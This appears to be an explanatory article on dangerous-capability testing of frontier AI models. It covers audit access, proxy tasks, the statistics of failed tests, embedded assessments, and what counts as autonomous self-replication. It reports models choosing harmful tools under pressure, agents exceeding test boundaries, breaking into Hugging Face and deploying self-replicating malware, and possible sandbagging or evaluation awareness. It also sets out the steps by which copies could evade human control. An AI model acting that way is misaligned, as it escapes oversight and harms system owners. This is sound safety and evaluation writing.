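# Self-Replication, Mass Persuasion and Pandemic-Pathogen Uplift: Testing Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capabilities

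## The list of dangerous capabilities and the ideas behind it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do some governments and independent groups. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) lists five capabilities the tests should look for: autonomous self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons (including autonomous ones), and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.

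The list appears in an article in the journal *Science*, as part of a call for regulators to require developers of frontier models to give outside auditors access. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. The auditors would work on the developer's premises from the start of a model's development, with full "white-box" access to the model and permission to fine-tune it. By contrast, policy in early 2024 required companies, at most, to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release.

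Two items on the list overlap heavily with the others. An AI system might need to break into computers to copy itself, and a pandemic pathogen can be used as a weapon. Self-replication, persuasion and pathogens are very different ways for a model to be dangerous. Autonomous self-replication means an AI system getting working copies of itself running on other computers, and keeping them running, without human help. Large-scale persuasion means changing the beliefs or behaviour of very many people through AI-generated messages or conversation. With pathogens, the model assists a person who intends the harm and does the work, and the worry is that it would enable many people to do what only a few specialists could do before.

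Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Their 23 co-authors included Andrew Yao, China's first winner of the Turing Award, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, several scholars of law and public policy, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the paper appeared. A few had ties to the industry. Jeff Clune, for example, was advising Google DeepMind, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023. The group called it a consensus paper, but the consensus is only among the signatories, who concede in the abstract that researchers disagree about how extreme risks from AI would arise and how to manage them.

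The paper came out on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI Safety Summit. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the paper and the standard AI textbook, was blunter than the paper in a University of Oxford press release that day, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. He called for strict government regulation in place of codes that the industry writes for itself, and complained, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies."

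### What the auditors would get to see

"White-box" is auditors' jargon for how far they can look inside a system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out the usual scale:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor sends the model questions and reads what comes back, sometimes including the model's written-out reasoning.
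- **Grey-box access:** the auditor also sees some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word.
- **White-box access:** the auditor sees everything, including the model's internal activity as it computes, and may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often put filters around them. With only black-box access, an auditor can't tell from a refusal alone whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or whether these safeguards blocked the answer. Deeper access helps auditors tell which. According to Charnock and colleagues, auditors with deeper access miss fewer dangerous capabilities, and with more time and context they are also less likely to report one that isn't there. Deeper access also lets outsiders check a company's claims.

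The call for access "from the start" rests on a different worry, that results from the end of a long development process may reveal little about the underlying model, especially after safety training. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had made this point a year earlier. Some harms can also occur without a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) has a separate class for risks that come from merely possessing a powerful model. A thief might take the model, or it might escape while the company's staff are using it, and either could happen before an audit held in the week before launch.

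*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, the October 2023 draft by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, listed only self-replication, breaking into computer systems and pandemic pathogens, and asked only that regulators themselves get access before deployment. Over the next seven months, they added persuasion and weapons to the list and made the request for access more detailed. They probably did so partly because of *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, a January 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others that the *Science* paper cites in support of its request for access. David Krueger co-wrote both papers.

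Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors deep access. An auditor could leak trade secrets or take know-how to a competitor, and staff have to look after the visitors. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with precautions that other industries already take, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site document rooms.

It is harder to say how much the extra access helps. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three kinds of audit and varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of questions allowed and the computing power available. For measuring unfairness between two groups, more questions and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. For catching a developer who hands over doctored answers, that access was decisive. For detecting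 lies by a language model, access to a single layer gave most of the benefit. None of the three audits concerned replication, persuasion or pathogens, and two used small models built for the purpose. The case for white-box access when testing for the capabilities on the 2024 list still rests more on argument than on measurement.

Auditors get far less access than the *Science* paper called for. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days in OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.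 Demand for auditors is nevertheless rising. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, though hiring auditors does not necessarily mean giving them white-box access.

### Weights, agents and the difference between can and will

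A trained model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model on suitable hardware. To copy itself, an AI system would mainly have to copy its weights.

Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Testing before release is more important for these models because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and safeguards on its own servers don't apply to copies run elsewhere.

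A model that only answers questions could hardly replicate itself. To do that, it has to be an agent, meaning a model connected to tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition that an agent pursues goals "with little to no human oversight". Turning a model into an agent can take little time. The *Science* paper gives the example of GPT-4, which was not autonomous when OpenAI released it, but which others quickly adapted to browse the web and operate software.

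Much confusion about test results comes from mixing up capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, with propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. A model might be able to write superb deceptive propaganda but never do so unless a user asks. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its own goals have gone wrong. Under that rule, a developer can't count a model's good behaviour as evidence of safety without strong evidence that the behaviour will last.

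The rule fits some dangers better than others. With pathogens, the human user supplies the intention, so the model's propensity matters mostly in whether it refuses. Self-replication may happen without anyone asking for it. In that case, a model that could copy itself but never would is harmless in that respect, and a capability test doesn't show whether it would. Persuasion can fit either case, since a political campaign might direct it or a chatbot might do it unasked.

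Capability is hard to measure because it depends on the conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as what a system can do, and how well, "in specific conditions". The same model may do more with better tools or a better-worded request, which is why Bengio and colleagues warned that a test can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

### Compared with what?

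People can also learn biology from libraries and search engines, so the relevant quantity for the pathogen item is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 10% of volunteers can complete a task using the internet alone, and 25% can when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. A model that scores very well on a biology exam may still give little uplift if people are held back by a lack of practical skill that they cannot get from text.

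The size of the added risk depends on the baseline, and definitions use different ones. In 2023, Anthropic measured added risk against search engines and textbooks, and deliberately left other companies' language models out of the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. The second baseline is the natural one for asking what difference a particular release makes. But if every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest, each release can appear to add little risk while the total keeps rising. Anthropic excluded other companies' models for much the same reason. It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom, and said that another company's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

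A threshold is a level of capability, set in advance, that triggers safeguards or other duties. Setting it beforehand matters because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the test results reassuring. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to adopt policies of this kind, which would tighten automatically if AI advanced fast and relax if it did not. Until such rules were ready, they asked companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific measures if a model showed specific capabilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy, an early example, set a threshold for autonomy at a 50% success rate on a fixed set of tasks. Nobody could claim that danger begins at exactly 50%, but a fixed number makes it harder to argue afterwards that the line was somewhere else.

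### Earlier lists

The *Science* list had several forerunners, all from 2023 and now mainly of historical interest. In May of that year, Shevlane and 20 co-authors, including Bengio, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, listed nine dangerous capabilities. These included what they called self-proliferation, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, and more general skills such as long-term planning. They focused on risks on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they too called for mandatory external audits. By then ARC Evals, a small non-profit testing team, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for signs of self-proliferation before their wider release.

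Governments and companies followed within months. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), released in July, set out voluntary commitments for companies to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks and for models' ability to "self-replicate". Anthropic published its policy in September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published in December, tracked four categories and graded each from low to critical. For persuasion, "low" meant a model about as convincing as a poor-quality article, and "critical" meant one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. OpenAI described these levels as speculative.

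| List | Self-replication | Persuasion | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Yes, as self-proliferation | Yes | Yes, under weapons acquisition |
| White House, July 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, with chemical and radiological risks |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes, with autonomy | No | Yes, under misuse |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2023 | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, under model autonomy | Yes | Yes, with chemical, radiological and nuclear threats |
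| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Persuasion stands out because half of these lists omit it. Anthropic's reasoning suggests why. Its policy covered only large-scale devastation that a model causes directly, and left misinformation and broader social effects to other work. A pandemic's deaths can be counted, but when a population gradually comes to believe something false, any resulting deaths are hard to trace to a model. OpenAI later made a similar division. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the company's framework, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour and product use. It also put autonomous replication among the "research categories", for capabilities that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking.

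## How a test for a dangerous capability works

No one can test directly whether a model would help cause a pandemic, so testers work backwards from the harm to something they can measure safely. They start with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm and how, and work out what capability an AI model would have to contribute. They then choose a proxy task, a safer or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one, and try to get the model's best performance on it, which is called elicitation. They compare the score with a threshold, and someone decides what to do about the model. A mistake at any step can make the conclusion wrong, even if the testers do every later step well.

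### From threat model to decision

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from several companies and publicly documents most of this chain. Its biology tests are a useful example because the lab was candid about their weaknesses.

The lab's threat model had four kinds of attacker, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of trained researchers. A model might greatly improve a novice's chances while adding almost nothing to a specialist's. For each kind of attacker, the lab relied on experts' hypotheses about what help would make the most difference. If those hypotheses are wrong about what holds attackers back, even a precise test will measure something irrelevant.

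Based on the threat model, the lab chose to test for expert-level scientific knowledge and the ability to troubleshoot practical laboratory work. It left out three other capabilities that it considered potentially important, including the ability to do biological research autonomously, because no standard tests for them existed.

The proxy tasks for troubleshooting were two published sets of questions about laboratory procedures. In one, the model had to find a planted mistake. Human experts found it 38.4% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini 45.1%. The other was multiple choice, and the experts scored 79.0% while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 76.9%. Both sets are safe to use because they involve no laboratory work, but real laboratory work doesn't come with a list of possible answers. The lab itself pointed to earlier studies in which models did well on questions about hazardous knowledge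 but gave people no significant advantage over the internet alone.

Elicitation is easy to do badly, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI notes that the harness, the software around a model, can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Shanghai AI Lab described its biology testing as "low-elicitation", and it gave the models no tools even on some question sets that assume them. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether elicitation was weak, so a good report has to describe the set-up. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says testers should disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results.

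A test's score depends on what somebody decides to count as a success. In the planted-mistake test, another AI model did the marking. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator that grew out of ARC Evals, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated some of the runs. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

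Shanghai AI Lab set its threshold for troubleshooting at a 41.3% error rate, which is the average of the experts' error rates on the planted-mistake questions (61.6%) and the multiple-choice questions (21.0%). A model reaches the threshold when its own average error rate falls that low. With an average of about 45%, o4-mini fell just short, although it beat the experts on one of the two sets. The lab thought that better elicitation might already bring some models past the threshold. There is no particular reason why danger should begin where a model matches experts on this average, and the lab called the threshold a preliminary reference that needed proper threat modelling behind it.

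Its second biology threshold, set at 55%, has a subtler problem. It applies to an average of two tests of knowledge and reasoning and two measures of how often the model refuses harmful requests. A very knowledgeable model that usually refuses can therefore get the same score as one that knows less and usually complies, even though only the first would provide much information to someone who got past the refusals.

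The next step is to decide how to respond to the result. Shanghai AI Lab could only recommend a response, since most of the models belonged to other companies. Inside a developer, the people who run the tests usually don't make the final decision either. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A sound test can therefore still lead to a bad decision, most obviously when the result is ambiguous and the launch date is already set. An ambiguous result can also lead a developer to be more careful. In 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution.

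### Four kinds of test

The proxy can take several forms, which differ greatly in price and in how close they come to the feared harm.

| Type of test | What it measures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions | Low; a tester can run thousands of questions on many models | Practical skill, long tasks, and what a real user would do with the answers |
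| Agent tasks in isolated environments | Whether a model can carry out a sequence of actions with tools | Moderate to high; engineers must build, secure and check each environment | Obstacles that exist only in the real world, and abilities that a better harness would reveal |
| Expert red-teaming | What skilled people can get a model to do when they actively look for problems | High; it takes scarce specialists' time | How often a problem would occur, and whatever these particular experts didn't think of |
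| Controlled trials with people | How much access to a model changes what people do or believe | Highest; recruitment, supervision and often months of work | Rare outcomes, unusually skilled or determined users, and models released after the trial began |

Question sets are popular because they are cheap to run and make models easy to compare. But once every model scores above the expert baseline, a question set can no longer show which model is the most worrying. In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 study, every model beat the expert baseline of 60.5% on a standard set of questions about hazardous biology, and the best reached 87.7%.

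An agent task is more realistic, because the model has to act and then deal with the consequences. Testers want the environment to be realistic but sealed off, and these aims conflict. They may also deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. So this kind of test carries its own risk, which grows with the capability being tested.

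Agent tasks can measure propensity as well as capability. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, self-replication, biology and chemistry. Each job came with a safe tool and a harmful one that the instructions warned against. All the tools were fake, so a model needed no dangerous skill to choose the harmful one. The benchmark ran each of its 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure on the measure of harmful choices. The score of o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, although its function and the warnings stayed the same.

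These striking numbers come from a test in which the safe tool always returned an error, so a model could obey the warning only by failing at its job. That is a fair test of whether a model will break a rule under pressure, but it is weaker evidence of how often a model would do harm in ordinary work, where the safe option usually functions.

In red-teaming, experts probe a model as an adversary might and change their approach as they learn. This helps them find problems that nobody had written a question about, but the results are hard to compare numerically because a second team might find more, or different, faults in the same model. Companies use red-teaming to test safeguards as well as capabilities. OpenAI says that work by British and American government testers led to concrete improvements in its protections against biological misuse.

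Only a trial with people measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, then compare the groups. For pathogens, such trials have to use harmless laboratory work, so even the most expensive kind of test relies on a proxy for the dangerous work.

### One programme, three dangers

Shanghai AI Lab's report is unusual in covering self-replication, persuasion and biology together, along with hacking and several other risks. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, developers should halt its development, deployment or both. The lab placed no model in the red zone in July 2025. The second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026),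 reports tests of 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Danger | Test in July 2025 | Verdict in July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Agents try to set up a working copy on other machines | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow | New scenario, in which the agent faces termination |
| Persuasion | Conversations with 8,913 people, and between models | Most models yellow | Conversations between models only |
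| Biology (with chemistry) | Question sets | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not retested |

(A reasoning model is one that works through a problem at length before it answers.)

In the persuasion test, each participant talked with a model about three of nine topics, which included self-driving cars, nuclear power and the use of AI in court decisions. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after each conversation. The model, posing as a helpful assistant, tried to move them towards the opposite view. Among the nine models with published results, the success rate ranged from 41.1% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to 63.1% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

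Those rates are less alarming than they sound, because any movement in the intended direction counted as a success, even if someone went from 2 to 3 and still firmly disagreed. The lab also describes no comparison group of people who answered the question twice without a conversation in between. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and a comparison group would have helped to separate that drift from persuasion. About 28% of conversations with Qwen moved people away from the target, which suggests that opinions were shifting for many reasons. The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the absolute rates because all the models faced the same test. Only about 15% of conversations with Claude Sonnet 4 backfired, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

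The verdicts for the three dangers are therefore not comparable. The "yellow" for persuasion is based on thousands of conversations with real people, while the verdict for biology is based on exam questions, which the lab doubted were a good substitute for measuring human uplift. The February edition doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out biology and tests persuasion by having models try to convince other models, which may or may not resemble convincing a person. Its testing also ended on 31 January 2026, before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and later models.

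### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that completes a task under fair conditions can do that task, but if it fails, the testers learn only that it failed with those instructions, tools and number of attempts. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues warned that a system that doesn't show a capability in a test may well show it in a slightly different setting, or after further improvements are made following training.

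The asymmetry applies only to the task being tested, though. o4-mini beat experts at finding planted mistakes, which proves it has that skill. How strongly this suggests that it could help someone do something terrible depends on how good a proxy the task is.

Even a long run of failures only puts an upper limit on an agent's true success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a task 50 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 5.8%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the same limit. Getting the limit below 1% would take about 300 runs without a success, and getting it below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

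A 6% success rate offers little reassurance about a danger that has to happen only once, even though it would be far too low for a commercial product. Another 50 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that the runs resemble the real situation. If a better harness would raise the success rate to 40%, repeating the test 3,000 times with the old harness won't reveal it.

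High scores on the separate stages of a long task can overstate the danger. Suppose a task has five stages and a model succeeds at each 80% of the time. If the stages are independent and the model gets one try at each, it completes the whole task only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time. An average score can overstate the danger even more, because a model that always succeeds at four stages and always fails the fifth also averages 80% but never completes the task.

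If a model's success rate at each stage of a five-stage task rises from 80% to 90%, its overall success rate rises from 33% to 59%. If the model stays the same but gets a second try at every stage, each stage succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task about 82%. A modest improvement or a second try can therefore make an unreliable system fairly reliable, so a low score on a long task may not stay low.

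Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or underperform on purpose. Either would make a failed test even weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of the limits of testing a finished model.

Shanghai AI Lab reported that no model crossed a red line, but its results support only the weaker claim that no test showed a crossing. For hacking, the lab conceded that existing benchmarks are not comprehensive or realistic enough to assess the red line properly.

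Bengio and colleagues concluded that any decision that relies on a model *not* having a capability needs a large safety margin, so the threshold should sit well below the level at which real danger would begin. A wide margin will sometimes restrict a harmless and useful model, but better tests would allow smaller margins. They also concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Developers would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. A few failed attempts at a proxy task would not be enough, because the developer would also have to explain why those failures are evidence of low risk.

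### Who tests, and with what access

Developers do most of the testing themselves, but governments and private and non-profit groups also do some. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, under voluntary agreements. Outside testers don't always run their own experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also counts reviews of the company's own methods and probing by subject experts as external testing.

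*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, until recently, most outside testers examined models through external interfaces before release. METR had relatively generous access of this kind when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It could use the final model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw written reasoning. It also got a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

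Remote testing of a finished model also can't show how well the company's monitoring and internal rules would contain a model before release. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which arose much earlier in development.

After that attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would become embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

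According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

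The terms are stricter than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. But Transluce takes no payment, may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to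 deepen the relationships over time.

By the standard of the 2024 *Science* paper, this is real progress on one point, because outsiders now work on the premises and examine training as well as the finished product. But the programme concentrates on alignment and safeguards, meaning how models tend to behave and whether the company would catch them misbehaving. This bears on whether a model might copy itself unasked. It reveals little about how much help a model could give someone with a pathogen or how well it could sway voters, which are exactly the capabilities the paper recommended that auditors look for.

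*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a higher standard, in which evaluators see as much as company staff who do similar work. Even then, the public may not see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on unusually deep access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

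## What counts as autonomous self-replication

Autonomous self-replication requires working copies on other computers that keep running without human help. Unused weights on a disk are not a working copy. A second copy on the same machine doesn't count either, because whoever controls the machine can switch off both. A system that needs a person to pay the bills or repair the software isn't running without human help.

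### Four things the system would have to do

*RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities. The institute identified them by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work backwards from an accident to everything that must go wrong first.

The agent would need money or computing power to run new copies. Large models need expensive hardware, and someone pays for every hour a copy runs, even if they don't know it.

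The model would also need a copy of its own weights. This is trivial for an open-weight model. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, the difficulty depends as much on the company's security as on the model's abilities.

The agent must then get the copy running on new computers. Weights do nothing by themselves, so it has to set up the software that runs them and the harness that lets the model act.

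Finally, the copy must keep its access to the new computers and avoid coming back under human control for an extended period.

The institute argues that a model that can't do all these things probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that passes every separate test could. The argument also assumes that the model has to do everything itself, when a human accomplice could supply the money or the weights. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who wrote the paper behind the tests, warn that replication could emerge through further improvement "or with human assistance".

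Other groups define self-replication differently. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which requires a system to make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. The definition leaves out the ability to escape from a developer's control so that it remains useful after someone has leaked or stolen the weights. Liu and colleagues require only that a system create a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. OpenAI's definition is the most demanding and includes illegal activities that add up to severe harm.

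| Definition | Obtaining resources | Getting the weights out | Running on new computers | Persisting | Causing severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Required | Not required | Required | Not listed | Not required |
| AI Security Institute, 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Required | Not listed | Required | Required | Required |
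| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Not listed | Not listed, though the copy must include the weights | Required | Not listed | Not required |

So two researchers can watch the same experiment and disagree, in good faith, about whether a model replicated itself.

### Worms, backups, thieves and wishes

Zhou and Freeman (2026) explain in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a computer worm spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, with no person directing it. A conventional worm follows the instructions its author wrote and tends to fail on a system the author didn't plan for. An AI system could work out what to do on an unfamiliar device, but its size is a disadvantage. A worm can be tiny, while one model that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used in their experiments for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* takes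 up about 119 gigabytes and needs a computer powerful enough to run it.

A worm that carried a model's weights would be both self-replicating malware and a self-replicating model. But an agent that releases an ordinary worm has not replicated itself. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* (2026) reports that Claude agents did something like this in an Anthropic experiment, where the malware copied itself but the agents did not.

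Copying files isn't enough either, or every agent that backed up a server would qualify. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) suggest a useful test, under which copying weights, acquiring computing power or restarting a system adds to a population of AI systems only if it produces another active system that can help to add more. They also count a controlling agent and its helpers as one system when they act as one, so splitting work among ten assistants does not by itself add ten systems.

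If people steal a model's weights, that is not autonomous self-replication, because people do the copying. Theft matters here mainly because it removes one obstacle to self-replication, and the thieves can also retrain the model to do the remaining steps better.

Self-replication is distinct from self-improvement. A model could copy itself a thousand times without becoming more capable, or design its own successor without ever leaving the company's servers. OpenAI used to group the two under "model autonomy" but separated them in 2025, partly because they need different tests. Each can still contribute to the other. For example, copies with spare computing power could use it to train a better version.

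None of the definitions in the table requires the model to want to replicate. OpenAI's covers models that act on instructions or on their own initiative. The AI Security Institute tests self-replication as a prerequisite for evading human control, which leaves open whether a model would try. People disagree about how reassuring a lack of desire to replicate should be. When it introduced *RepliBench*, the institute argued that independence from humans would be useful for a wide range of goals, and that models may be limited more by capability than by motivation. Air and colleagues think that current systems may not yet have any persistent motivation to copy themselves, but they expect training to change this, because an agent with a long task does better if nobody switches it off before it finishes.

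### Hard cases

If researchers tell a model to copy itself onto a machine they have prepared, and it does, the instruction doesn't disqualify the result, because the definition concerns ability. The prepared machine is a bigger problem, because the researchers have supplied the resources, and usually the weights and access as well. The experiment then tests only the third ability, running on new computers. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave their agents direct access to the target. They describe self-replication as one essential step in the wider threat, which is a fair description of what such an experiment can show. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the same experiment could count as a full success.

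A model might also install a different model's weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues tested them by having them install an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. This isn't literally self-replication, because it produces no new copy of Claude or GPT. The difference also matters in practice, because the next step depends on the ability of the newly installed model, and Qwen was worse at the task than Claude. Crawley and Tanaka would still count the new system as growth if it could help to add others. That seems right for anyone worried about an expanding group of AI systems, but not for anyone asking whether a particular frontier model can escape.

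Sometimes the new machine runs only part of the system and takes directions from a model running elsewhere. Critics objected that this was the case in the Anthropic experiments that Zhou and Freeman describe, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A simple test is whether the copy keeps running when someone switches off the original. If it stops, it was an extension of the original, and the usual way of shutting the system down still works.

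A copy that runs for an hour before a technician finds and deletes it has failed to persist. "Extended periods" doesn't specify how long a copy would have to survive. But a population of short-lived copies can continue if each makes enough new ones before it disappears.

A system that a criminal launches on purpose still replicates autonomously if it then finds its own computers and keeps itself running, just as a computer worm spreads by itself after somebody releases it. If the criminal has to rent each new machine, the replication isn't autonomous. Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as a separate threat from an AI system acting on its own initiative, and they think the second faces more obstacles. A frontier model that went rogue would have to get its weights out of the company or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware, whereas a criminal can download a suitable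 model and train away its refusals.

### Why an off switch in one place stops working

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can stop it. Once independent copies run elsewhere, someone has to find and disable every copy, because any that is left running may be able to replicate again.

Copies of open-weight models already run on computers all over the world, beyond their developers' control, but each copy has a human operator who can turn it off. When a self-replicating system copies itself to a computer, the computer's owner may not know that the copy is there.

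Kinniment and colleagues also worried about the limits of testing before release, which shows only what a model can do with a limited budget and limited time. If the model can multiply outside human control, testers would have to consider what it might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies, and even crude schemes such as blackmail could do serious damage on that scale.

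### Copies have to appear faster than they disappear

Crawley and Tanaka use a model from ecology to work out under what conditions a few escaped copies would become many. In each period, every system in a population of N tries once to add more. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ systems on average, and a fraction μ of the existing systems is lost. The expected change is therefore N(κq − μ), so the population grows on average only if q is greater than μ/κ.

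Suppose that each copy makes one attempt a week, a success adds two copies, and computer owners and security teams remove 30% of the copies each week. The population grows only if more than 15% of attempts succeed. At a success rate of 10%, a population of 1,000 gains 200 copies and loses 300, so it is dying out. At 20%, it gains 400 and loses 300, so it grows by 10% a week.

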